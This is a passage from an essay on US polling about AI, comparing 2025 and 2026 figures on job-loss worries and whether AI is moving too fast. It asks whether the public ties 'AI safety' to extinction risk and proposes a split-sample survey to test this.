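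Jobs are one likely candidate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in April 2025 that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Quinnipiac repeated several of the questions in March 2026, and Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) report the results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked employed people a similar question in February and March. The table gives the main figures from these polls.

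| What people thought about AI | Early 2026 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| It will reduce job opportunities in general | 70% | 56% |
| It will make their own job obsolete | 30% | 21% |
| It will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% | 44% |
| They are somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours | 41% of employed people | Not asked |

Fears about nearer harms were thus growing quickly, and most Americans held at least one of them. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk. This fits the prediction that weaker concerns would reach more people than the fear of extinction, but it does not show that they displaced that fear. Someone can worry about both losing their job and human survival, and a larger share were concerned about survival in September (73%) than had expected fewer jobs in March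 (70%).

### Questions that many different worries could answer

The best-known finding about American opinion on AI is that most people think it is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults chose "too quickly" in February and 2% chose "too slowly". An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found majorities for "too quickly" among Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) in a poll that ended on 1 June. Majorities in both parties agreed even though politicians had spent two years arguing over whether AI safety was a cover for censorship.

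But the answers don't show why people want AI to slow down. A parent who worries about homework, an accountant who expects to lose a job and a researcher who fears extinction can all give the same answer. So can someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area. Annenberg also asked people how positive or negative they expect AI's effect on the United States to be over the coming decade, and the answers have the same problem. A person could choose the most negative answer because they expect unemployment or because they expect human extinction.

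The way a pollster introduces AI may also affect the answers. Quinnipiac University (2026) described AI in its March poll as technology that lets computers do human tasks, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". This description is fair, but it is likely to make people think of ChatGPT before a machine that resists its operators. In the same poll, 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, while 80% were somewhat or very concerned about it. Many of these concerns must be fairly general, so it would be unwise to treat them as considered judgments about one particular risk.

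### Does the public connect its fears with the words?

The polls refute the prediction that the public hears *only* the weaker message. More than a quarter of voters think extinction likely, which they would hardly do if they had heard only about chatbots using offensive language. But none of the questions described here contains the words "AI safety" or "alignment". A voter may have learned of the danger from a film, a headline or the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and still believe that "AI safety" means preventing offensive language. The warning would then have reached the public even though the term had lost its original meaning. The 2023 extinction statement, which used neither term, may have helped spread the warning without them.

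A survey could test this by varying the label. Pollsters would ask a random half of their sample what they think "AI safety" researchers are trying to prevent, ask the other half the same about "AI alignment" researchers, and sort the answers by hand. They could also ask one half whether the government should spend more on "AI safety" and the other half whether it should spend more on "preventing human extinction from AI". If The Argument had split the 3,008 voters it polled this way, each version would have gone to about 1,504 people, and a gap of more than about 3.6 percentage points would have been unlikely to arise by chance (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/1,504) ≈ 0.036).

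Such a survey would support the prediction if most people thought "AI safety" was about offensive or inaccurate chatbots and few mentioned extinction. But it would measure only what the terms mean to people now. To show that the public's understanding of them had changed, the pollsters would also need comparable answers from before ChatGPT, when most Americans had probably never heard either term.
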